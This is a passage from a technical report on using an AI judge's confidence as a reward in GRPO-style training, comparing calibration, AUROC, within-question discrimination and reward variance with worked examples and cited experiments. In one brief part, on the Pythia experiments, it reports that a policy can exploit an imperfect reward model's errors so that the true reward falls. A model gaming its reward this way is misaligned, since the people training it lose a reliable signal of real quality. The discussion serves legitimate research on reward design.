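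The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose Judge E gives 0.2 to correct answers and 0.1 to incorrect ones on easy questions, but 0.9 and 0.8 on hard questions. It is wrongly more confident on hard questions than on easy ones, but within each question it always gives correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

| | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.765 |
| Resolution | 0.2025 | 0.25 |
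| Pooled AUROC | 0.95 | 0.0975 |
| AUROC within each question | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean reward of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, per question | 0 | 0.1 |

If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, Judge E gives exactly the same advantages as a perfect answer key, yet anyone choosing a judge by ECE or pooled AUROC would reject it. Resolution does rank E above D, but only slightly, even though E is a perfect reward and D is useless.

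Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that when parts of a test set differ in difficulty, pooling them can reverse which of two confidence methods ranks higher. It therefore computes AUROC separately for each part and averages the results. For a reward, the same separation has to be made for each question.

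### How much of a pooled AUROC is about difficulty

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(different questions).

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both answers are to the same question. It is usually tiny because most pairs in a large dataset combine answers to different questions. In Judge D's dataset, which has 100 questions and the same number of answers to each, λ is 0.19%. If a test has only one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC includes no same-question comparisons.

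Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured both parts for five open models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. One of their four measures was self-certainty, which Zhao and colleagues had used as a reward, in a version that looks only at the 20 most probable tokens. These are the averages over the three tests:

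| Model | Same-question AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.632 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.844 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.618 | 0.835 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.501 | 0.760 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.680 |

Gemma 4-26B has a respectable pooled AUROC of 0.760, but its same-question comparisons are no better than chance. The pooled figure barely reflects this problem because, on average, 99% of the pairs came from different questions. Different-question comparisons scored higher than same-question ones in all 60 combinations of model, test and measure, although the confidence interval for the difference included zero in 13 of them.

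Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. They make comparisons between different questions easier, but they provide no pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues checked this by keeping only the questions with both kinds of answer and measuring how well average self-certainty ranks those questions by the model's accuracy. The chance of ranking a pair of questions correctly fell from 0.733 to 0.661, which was no longer clearly above the corresponding figure for ranking answers within a question, 0.615. So among the questions a policy can learn from, self-certainty is mediocre at both judging difficulty and ranking answers, and the pooled AUROC makes it look much better than it is.

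Bulut found a more extreme case using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether a solution would be correct. After only four tokens of the solution, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions to compare, with 256 solutions each, its average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, which is about chance. That is expected, because four tokens reveal little about a solution. The pooled score is surprisingly high, and it shows how well a probe can score using information about the problem alone.

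Bulut also scored 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 without reading them, giving each solution the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. These scores had a pooled AUROC of 0.873, but using them as a reward would teach the policy to give wrong answers. If six of ten answers to a problem are correct, each correct answer scores 0.556 because five of the other nine are correct, while each wrong answer scores 0.667 because six of the other nine are correct.

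Confidence can be a better guide to individual answers than this. When *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared only answers to questions with identical difficulty scores, confidence stated in words still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. An estimate that also used a record of the model's past attempts reached 0.79. These figures probably overstate the signal available for training, because two questions with the same difficulty score can still differ in how hard they are for a particular model. According to the paper, the record of past attempts supplies information about this model-specific difficulty, but that information would cancel in the advantage.

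### The reward gap as a covariance

The number that matters for training is the reward gap, the mean reward of the correct answers to a question minus the mean reward of the incorrect ones. It has a simple connection to the covariance between confidence and correctness.

Take one question that the policy answers correctly with probability p. Let c be the judge's confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Write μ₁ for the average confidence in correct answers and μ₀ for the average confidence in incorrect ones. Then

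E[c·y] = p·μ₁

E[c] = p·μ₁ + (1 − p)·μ₀

Cov(c, y) = E[c·y] − E[c]·p = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Dividing by p(1 − p) gives

reward gap = μ₁ − μ₀ = Cov(c, y) / (p(1 − p)).

This holds for any judge, calibrated or not. In the group of four, E[c·y] is (0.9 + 0.5)/4 = 0.35, E[c] is 0.6 and p is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, and dividing it by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives a reward gap of 0.2. Subtracting the average for incorrect answers, 0.5, from the average for correct ones, 0.7, gives the same result.

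Now suppose the judge is calibrated within the question, so that among the answers to this question with confidence c, a share c is correct. Then E[c·y] = E[c²] and E[c] = p, so the covariance is E[c²] − E[c]², which is the variance of the confidence. For such a judge,

reward gap = Var(c) / (p(1 − p)).

Judge B gave half of the answers 0.9 and half 0.3, with 60% correct overall. The variance is 0.3² = 0.09 and p(1 − p) is 0.24, so the reward gap is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. The direct calculation again agrees, since correct answers average 0.75 and incorrect ones 0.375. This fraction is also Judge B's resolution divided by its uncertainty, so for a judge calibrated on a single question, resolution measures how much there is to learn from the judge.

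The variance formula fails for a miscalibrated judge. Judge C's confidences of 0.99 and 0.80 have a variance of 0.009, so the formula would give a reward gap of 0.038. The true gap is 0.119, because accuracy differs between the two halves by much more than confidence does.

The covariance also appears directly in the training update. For a policy that gives either a good or a bad answer, Rad and colleagues show that the expected change in the logit is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in average advantage between good and bad answers. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, that product is Cov(c, y).

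A quite different way of training leads to the same covariance. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes the method of keeping only successful answers and training the policy to imitate them. One version of this for a judge is to keep each answer with a probability equal to its confidence. The share of correct answers among those kept is then

E[c·y] / E[c] = p + Cov(c, y) / E[c].

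With Judge B, imitating the kept answers perfectly would raise accuracy from 60% to 75%. A perfect answer key would raise it to 100%, so Judge B achieves 0.15/0.40 = 37.5% of the possible gain, which equals its reward gap. Judge A would leave accuracy at 60%, and Judge C would raise it only to about 63% because its confidences are all high and nearly every answer is kept. This method doesn't subtract a group average, so a bonus shared by every answer to a question weakens the signal, though it would be harmless in GRPO.

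Russo's general formula gives the ratio of the improvement from an imperfect reward to the improvement from the true one. This ratio is the correlation between the two rewards multiplied by the ratio of their spreads, each measured relative to that reward's average. For Judge B, both factors happen to equal 0.612, so the improvement is 0.375 times what the true reward would give. The analysis assumes exact imitation, so it doesn't predict how much a real training run would improve.

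### Calibrated over the dataset, misleading on every question

The variance formula applies only if the judge is calibrated within each question, but calibration tests normally cover a whole dataset. Splitting the resolution into two parts shows what those tests miss.

Let a(c) be the share of correct answers among all answers in the dataset with confidence c. The resolution is the variance of a(c). By the law of total variance,

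resolution = Var(E[a(c) | question]) + E[Var(a(c) | question)].

If the judge is calibrated over the dataset, a(c) equals c. The between-question term is then the variance of the questions' average confidences, and the within-question term is the average variance of confidence among answers to the same question. All of Judge D's resolution of 0.2025 comes from the between-question term.

A more realistic judge, Judge F, might give half of the answers to an easy question 0.9 and half 0.7, and half of the answers to a hard question 0.3 and half 0.1. Suppose the dataset has as many easy questions as hard ones, and that these confidences match the accuracy within each question. The resolution is then 0.10, of which 0.09 lies between questions and 0.01 within them. Only the within-question part can contribute to training. The pooled AUROC is 0.85 and the within-question AUROC is 0.656, much like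 the figures for the two Qwen models above. The reward gap is 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625 for both kinds of question, since p is 0.8 for easy questions and 0.2 for hard ones.

But a large within-question term doesn't guarantee a useful reward. For example, Judge G scores 100 answers to an easy question and 100 to a hard one, using only the confidences 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Confidence 0.7 | Confidence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
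| Easy question | 68 of 80 correct (85%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
| Hard question | 2 of 20 correct (10%) | 12 of 80 correct (15%) |
| Both together | 70 of 100 correct | 30 of 100 correct |

Pooled over both questions, Judge G is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.70. But on each question, the answers it gives a confidence of 0.3 are right more often than those it gives 0.7. The reward gap is −0.027 on both questions, so training would slowly make the policy worse. Yet most of the resolution, 0.0256 out of 0.04, lies within questions, and the variance formula would predict a reward gap of +0.21.

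This is possible because calibration over a dataset only constrains averages. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.7, 70% must be correct, but that group can mix answers to an easy question, 85% of them correct, with answers to a hard question, 10% of them correct. For Judge G, a confidence of 0.7 mostly indicates that the question is easy.

A real judge could end up like this if, for instance, it favored short answers. Easy questions tend to have short solutions, so favoring short answers would look sensible over a dataset. But among the answers to one question, the short ones may be those that leave out the reasoning. Bulut found two problems where the failed solutions were a quarter to a sixth as long as the correct ones.

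Fitting a correction such as Platt scaling to labelled answers from many questions won't reveal the problem. Judge G's confidences are already calibrated, so the best fit would leave them unchanged. No correction that preserves the order of the confidences could fix the ranking within each question.

Judge D has the opposite limitation. It is calibrated within each question, since 95% of the answers to an easy question are correct and all of them get 0.95, but its confidence doesn't vary among the answers to a question. A calibrated judge is useful for training only if its confidence varies among the answers to one question and is calibrated within that question too.

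### Which confidence method picks the right answer?

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They were studying a way of choosing an answer after training, not a reward. In ordinary self-consistency, a model answers a question several times and the most frequent answer wins. Their variant, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), gives answer i a vote of

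wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T),

where c is the model's confidence in its own answer and the temperature T controls how much differences in confidence matter. Adding b to every confidence multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(b/T), so the votes don't change. CISC therefore ignores question-wide shifts just as GRPO does, which makes it a reasonable, if indirect, test of a confidence method as a reward.

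The experiment used nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, ranging from 2 to 123 billion parameters. They answered about 17,000 questions from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) and Big-Bench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). Each model wrote 30 answers per question.

The researchers obtained the model's confidence in four ways. In Verbal Binary, the model rates its confidence as 0 or 1, and in Verbal 0–100, it gives a number from 0 to 100. P(True) uses the same prompt as Verbal Binary but takes the probability of the token "1" instead of the written digit. Response Probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the reasoning and answer. The researchers tuned T separately for each model and method on a tenth of the data.

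To measure each method's ability to tell answers to one question apart, they defined within-question discrimination (WQD):

WQD = (1/N) · Σ_q Σ_(r ∈ R⁺) Σ_(s ∈ R⁻) [c(r) > c(s)].

R⁺ and R⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers to question q, the bracket is 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence and 0 if not, and N is the total number of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. As printed, the formula gives no credit for ties, but Taubenfeld and colleagues report 52.2% for a method that can only write 0 or 1 as its confidence, which suggests that their calculation gave ties some credit.

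WQD counts pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so questions with an even mix of the two get the most weight. A question with 15 right answers out of 30 supplies 225 pairs, one with a single right answer supplies 29, and one with no right answers supplies none. This weight is proportional to p(1 − p), the factor that connects the reward gap to the covariance. The weighting can change the result. With one of Zhou and colleagues' measures, Gemma 4-26B's within-question AUROC is 0.568 if every question counts equally and 0.498 if every pair does.

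The results below are averages over the models and datasets. ECE and the Brier score were measured after temperature scaling. The saving is the percentage fewer answers that CISC needs to match the accuracy of ordinary voting. With P(True), ten weighted answers were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, a saving of 46%.

| Method | Saving with ten answers | WQD | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
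| Verbal Binary | 10% | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 |
| Verbal 0–100 | 30% | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 |
| Response Probability | 31% | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 |
| P(True) | 46% | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 |

Verbal Binary had by far the best ECE but saved the least. P(True) uses the same prompt and differs only in reading the digit's probability instead of the digit itself. Its ECE is six times as large, but it saves more than four times as much. All four methods rank in the same order by WQD as by savings.

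That is good evidence against choosing by ECE, but weaker evidence for choosing by WQD. With only four methods, a metric unrelated to the savings would match their order by chance one time in 24. Two of the four methods also save nearly the same amount, 30% and 31%, and both save 22% with five answers instead of ten.

The paper also overstates the case against calibration metrics by saying that the verbal methods have the best ECE and Brier scores. Verbal Binary has the best ECE, but its Brier score is worse than P(True)'s. Verbal 0–100 has the best Brier score, but its ECE is worse than P(True)'s. The results show that calibration was a poor guide to the savings, but they don't show that better calibration generally went with smaller savings.

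WQD doesn't seem to predict where CISC helps most. Averaging the published P(True) figures over the nine models gives a higher WQD on MATH (about 64%) than on Big-Bench-Hard (57%), yet the saving was smaller on MATH (34%) than on Big-Bench-Hard (47%). The saving also depends on how quickly ordinary voting improves with more answers, which varies between datasets. WQD is therefore more useful for comparing methods on the same answers than for comparing datasets.

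Some smaller results do bear on training. For Gemma 2-9B on MATH, the larger the difference in confidence between two answers, the more often the one with higher confidence was correct. A reward that uses the size of differences needs this relationship. Scale also matters, because P(True) tends to give very similar confidences to all the answers to a question. Without the rescaling by T, P(True)'s saving fell from 46% to 32%. Two PhD students also looked for flawed reasoning in 90 answers without seeing the model's confidence. They found it in 67% of the answers with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence, so the scores do reflect something about the reasoning.

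But voting tolerates a weak confidence signal better than training does. When Taubenfeld and colleagues dropped the vote and took the answer with the highest P(True) out of ten, accuracy was 4.5% lower, in relative terms, than with ordinary voting. A signal with a WQD of 62% can improve a majority vote but is too weak to replace one. GRPO has no vote to supplement the signal, although it can average a weak signal over many groups.

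Voting can also hide good discrimination. Zhou and colleagues describe five answers, four of which agree on the same wrong result. If the correct answer gets a weight of 2 and each wrong one a weight of 1, the confidence ranking is perfect, but the wrong result still wins the vote 4 to 2. In GRPO, the same weights would give the correct answer an advantage of +0.8 and each wrong one −0.2.

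## How the size of the reward gap sets the speed of learning

A ranking metric such as AUROC or WQD leaves out how far apart the scores are. Judges B and C have the same AUROC, but Judge B scores the two halves of the answers 0.9 and 0.3, while Judge C scores them 0.99 and 0.80. Since the better half contains 75% of the correct answers and 12.5% of the incorrect ones, the mean rewards are:

| | Judge B | Judge C |
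|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.943 |
| Incorrect answers | 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375 | 0.125 × 0.99 + 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.824 |
| Reward gap | 0.375 | 0.119 |

If the algorithm only subtracts the group average, Judge C pushes the policy towards correct answers a little under a third as strongly as Judge B does. Suppose a single logit controls whether the policy answers correctly, and each judge's scoring of correct and incorrect answers stays the same throughout training. With a learning rate of 1, the expected update takes the policy from 60% to 90% accuracy in 31 steps with Judge B and 98 steps with Judge C.

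On this question, a learning rate 3.2 times as high would make training with Judge C as fast as training with Judge B. But the learning rate applies to all questions, so raising it can't correct for a judge that spreads its scores widely on some questions and narrowly on others. Raising it also amplifies noise in the rewards as much as the signal.

It helps to split the gap into two factors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the confidence over the answers to one question, and ρ its correlation with correctness. The covariance in the earlier formula for the reward gap is ρ · σ · √(p(1 − p)), so

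reward gap = ρ · σ / √(p(1 − p)).

Both judges have a ρ of 0.612, but σ is 0.3 for Judge B and 0.095 for Judge C. A ranking metric reflects ρ but not σ.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation removes σ from the formula. The gap becomes ρ/√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.612/0.49 = 1.25 for both judges. This is the right correction for a judge whose scores are informative but compressed.

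But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies meaningless differences, as the earlier group of four wrong answers showed. If Judge A's scores vary at random around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.001, subtracting only the mean gives a typical advantage of 0.001, against 0.3 for Judge B, so Judge A's scores hardly move the policy. After the division, the typical advantage is 1 for both judges.

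Random scores favor correct and incorrect answers equally on average, but within a single group they usually favor one or the other. In a group of eight with four correct answers, the standardized gap from random scores averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.76, about 60% of Judge B's gap of 1.25. If a judge is as informative as Judge B on one question in ten but gives random, nearly equal scores on the other nine, those nine supply 90% of the total squared advantage when scores are divided by the group's standard deviation, compared with about 0.01% without that division.

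*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by training with and without the division. When a learned reward model scored open-ended answers, dropping the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's writing. With sparse, noise-free rewards, dropping it made little difference. A judge's confidence is more like the learned reward model's scores. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) sets out the opposing argument, that the division makes training steadier by stopping questions with widely spread rewards from dominating the update.

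Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) notes that when the standard deviation is very small, this constant dominates the denominator and the advantages shrink towards zero. This protection is limited, because with a constant of 0.0001, a group whose standard deviation is 0.001 still gets advantages at 91% of full size.

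A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that each group's total weight is then proportional to its share of the batch's reward variance, whereas dividing by the group's own standard deviation gives every group the same total weight. A batch-wide divisor would correct Judge C's narrow scale if it were equally narrow on every question, and would keep the gaps in near-ties small.

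The order of the scores determines the whole update only when a group has two answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The answer with the higher score gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the judge gave them 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.601 and 0.600.

### Ties and saturation

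Judges that write their confidence as a number often give several answers the same score. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct.

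If Gemini gave each answer a confidence of 100 independently at that rate, two answers would both get 100 in 47% of cases. Answers to the same question share its difficulty, so they probably tie more often. The stated confidences still had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, but those were calculated by pooling answers to different questions.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) directly measured how often responses to the same prompt receive the same score. GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores. These were ratings of quality, and most of the responses came from different models or system prompts. Samples from a single policy would probably be more alike and tie at least as often.

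GPT-5 could detect differences between some of these tied responses. Landesberg took 3,662 pairs that had tied even though their reference scores differed, and asked GPT-5 to compare the two responses in each pair side by side. It chose one of them in 98% of cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

How badly scores saturate depends on the model. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The scores of two Qwen3 judges bunched near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale.

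When every answer in a group gets the same score, the group produces no update. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that this is hard to notice, since loss curves and accuracy can look stable while the policy learns nothing. The opposite problem occurs when one answer's score differs from the rest. If a judge gives seven answers 0.95 and the eighth 0.98, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if the eighth were the only correct answer. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* proves that this holds however small the gap between the two scores, as long as no constant is added to the standard deviation.

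One can avoid most ties by using the probabilities behind the written number. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, did this with Qwen3-32B. On a set of film reviews, the model wrote only eight different confidences, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Instead of taking the written digits at face value, they averaged over all the digits the model could have written, weighted by probability:

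confidence (in percent) = 10 · E[first digit] + E[second digit].

This gave 630 different values on the film reviews and up to 2,227 on other datasets. But AUROC, averaged over four datasets, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. So most of the new distinctions carried little information about correctness, and dividing by the standard deviation would still turn them into full-sized advantages.

Averaging several scores for the same answer also breaks ties. *IRPM* (2026) reports that, for a judge trained to score answers one at a time, averaging eight scores cut the share of tied pairs from 8.2% to 0.47%.

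### Reward variance and the time needed to improve

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough treatment of spread. It studies training on human preferences, where a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores the policy's answers. The true reward, what people actually want, is unknown during training. But the paper's theory covers any reward, including a judge's confidence.

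They define accuracy, which is closely related to WQD, as the share of pairs of answers to the same question that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. Reward variance is the variance of the reward over the answers the policy gives to one question. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers. It is σ² in the formula above, which is 0.09 for Judge B and 0.009 for Judge C.

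Their first theorem gives a minimum for the time t that the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a chosen amount:

t ≥ K · V^(−1/3).

V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training questions. K depends on the chosen improvement, the maximum length of an answer, the penalty for drifting from the initial model, and how strongly the model's logits respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward used for training. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient is small when the variance is small. The gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues rule that out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

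Going from Judge B's variance to Judge C's multiplies this minimum by 2.15. In the example with one logit, the time grew by a factor of 3.16, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem gives only a lower bound on training time. For policies with a separate parameter for each answer, the paper proves a stronger bound that grows as V^(−1/2), which matches the factor of 3.16. Neither bound guarantees that a high variance will make the true reward rise.

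The second theorem also covers policies with one parameter per answer. It shows that, for any initial policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can make it rise quickly. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same reward. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one excellent answer and low rewards to the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2%, yet the policy soon learns to give the excellent answer.

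Accuracy itself isn't harmful. By a fuller version of the theorem, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to slow learning and others to fast learning. The result applies only to training. If a reward model is used only to pick the best of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate one is always optimal, because the choice depends only on how it ranks them.

A third theorem shows that the best reward model can differ from one policy to another. A judge may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers but nearly equal scores to another's. Reward variance therefore has to be measured on the current policy's own answers, and a measurement from the start of training can go out of date.

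### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several rewards. The reward model ArmoRM served as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy between 100% and 0%. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the questions. This sixth reward ranks every pair correctly but has little variance.

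| Reward | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 |

The training algorithm, RLOO, used two answers per question. It subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same question from each answer's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, using one of the trained reward models even beat training on the true reward. With longer training, gains from the imperfect rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited their errors.

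Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. It correlated most strongly, at 0.940, with the average of reward variance and accuracy, where accuracy was measured on both on-policy and other answers. This fits the formula for the reward gap, which multiplies the spread of the scores by their correlation with correctness.

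The correlations themselves are weak evidence. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to make the point. With only six data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and in the paper's own replications the figure for variance was much lower:

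| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial fine-tuning | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

The combined measure predicts well in four of the five experiments. In the other, the five trained models had nearly the same variance (0.685 to 0.755), which left little for the measure to predict.

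Before training, Razin and colleagues rescaled every reward to have the same overall spread across 5,000 answers to 500 questions, so the variances in the first table are roughly the share of each reward's total variance that lies within questions. If Judge C gave similarly compressed scores on every question, the rescaling would undo the compression. It doesn't do so for the squeezed reward, because only half of that reward's questions are squeezed, and the slow progress with that reward is close to what we would expect from discarding those questions. The experiment therefore supports the view that a reward needs spread among the answers to each question, but it doesn't test the effect of a narrow scale by itself. In preliminary runs, multiplying the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends.

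High reward variance does not help if the reward model ranks outputs poorly. In another set of runs with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy for every policy. Pythia-1B trained on RM-Gemma-2B had the largest gain in the reward it was trained on, 0.474, but its true reward rose by only 0.108, compared with 0.148 to 0.176 for the other three reward models.

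An appendix reports the same runs with GRPO in place of RLOO, where variance doesn't predict the gain in true reward. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance (0.405) produced the largest gain, 0.131, while RM-Gemma-2B, with a variance of 0.549, produced a gain of 0.080. For two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the gains from the four reward models were too close together to rank. One would expect this if the runs used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two answers per question, that division leaves only the sign of each difference. The squeezed reward would then give practically the same updates as the true one, but the GRPO runs did not include it.

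### Leaving out questions with little spread

Another way to handle near-equal scores is to skip the questions that produce them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three algorithms by how they treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO (from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*) does not, and DAPO changes which groups are included. Groups to skip are easy to identify with right-or-wrong rewards, because their answers are all correct or all incorrect, but continuous rewards need a threshold for how close the scores must be before a group is skipped.

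In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) reward a policy with the average probability it gives to the tokens of a reference answer after writing out its reasoning. This reward requires reference answers, whereas a judge's confidence could replace them. They sample eight responses to each question and drop the question if the standard deviation of the rewards is below a threshold. A question whose responses all score near 0 or all near 1 has a low standard deviation. The threshold follows a moving average of recent standard deviations because the typical spread shifts during training.

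Training Qwen2.5-7B without this filter lowered its score from 55.4 to 52.5 on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, and from 56.5 to 55.1 on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems. The filter's benefit is modest, and another result in the same comparison is a reason for caution. The reward also includes a correction that subtracts the same amount for every response to a question and sets negative results to zero. In GRPO the subtraction would cancel, leaving only the effect of the zeros, yet removing the correction lowered the two scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points. Either setting negative results to zero matters a lot, or differences of this size are partly chance.

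To study why such filters might work, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles, navigation and mathematics, and sorted the questions into six groups by reward variance. The reward's part of the gradient grew steadily with the variance, while the part from the penalties that keep the policy near its starting point and keep its answers varied stayed the same size. Those penalties therefore dominate the update on low-variance questions. They also trained a separate model on each quarter of the questions, and performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest.

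Their filter keeps the highest-variance questions until they account for a set share of the total variance. With GRPO, it raised the success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.1% to 21.1%. It gained 1.2 and 2.2 points on two mathematics tasks but lost 3.0 points on FrozenLake, a navigation game. With Dr. GRPO, the average gain over the four tasks was only 0.8 points. The smaller gain makes sense because Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so low-variance questions already have little influence.

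In these tasks the reward came from the environment, so most of its variance reflected real success and failure. A judge's confidence can vary for other reasons, and a filter that selects for spread will keep a question if the judge's scores vary widely, even if they are wrong. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when they made the movements in FrozenLake increasingly random. The filter had a clear advantage when up to half of the movement was random, but the advantage disappeared at 80% and above.

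## What is lost when confidence is turned into a yes-or-no reward

A blunter way to deal with bunched or compressed confidences is to discard their sizes and give an answer a reward of 1 if its confidence exceeds a chosen cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many systems use only rewards of 0 and 1 to make the scorer harder to exploit.

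### One point on the ROC curve

A judge's ROC curve has a point for every possible cut-off, and thresholding keeps just one of them. Youden's index measures how useful that point is:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

J is the share of correct answers that the judge approves minus the share of incorrect answers that it approves. Approved answers earn 1 and rejected ones earn 0, so J is also the mean reward of correct answers minus the mean reward of incorrect ones.

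With a single point left, the ROC curve consists of two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner to the point (FPR, TPR) and one from there to the top right corner. The area under the lower line is FPR · TPR/2, and the area under the upper one is (1 − FPR)(1 + TPR)/2. They add up to

AUROC = (1 + J)/2.

With a cut-off of 0.5, Judge B approves only the answers it gave 0.9, so J is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. Its AUROC doesn't change, because it had only two confidence levels. Judge C approves everything, since 0.99 and 0.80 both exceed 0.5. Its true and false positive rates are both 1, so J is 0 and the policy learns nothing, even though Judge C ranks the answers exactly as Judge B does.

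Miscalibration can destroy a usable signal in this way. Moving the cut-off to 0.9 restores the signal, and Judge C's J becomes 0.625 as well. For an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, that is a big improvement on the reward gap of 0.119 from Judge C's raw confidences.

Turning confidence into a yes-or-no reward loses information when the judge uses more than two confidence levels. In the earlier group of four, the correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and the wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. A cut-off of 0.8 or 0.4 gives a J of 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves one correct answer and one wrong one, so J is 0.

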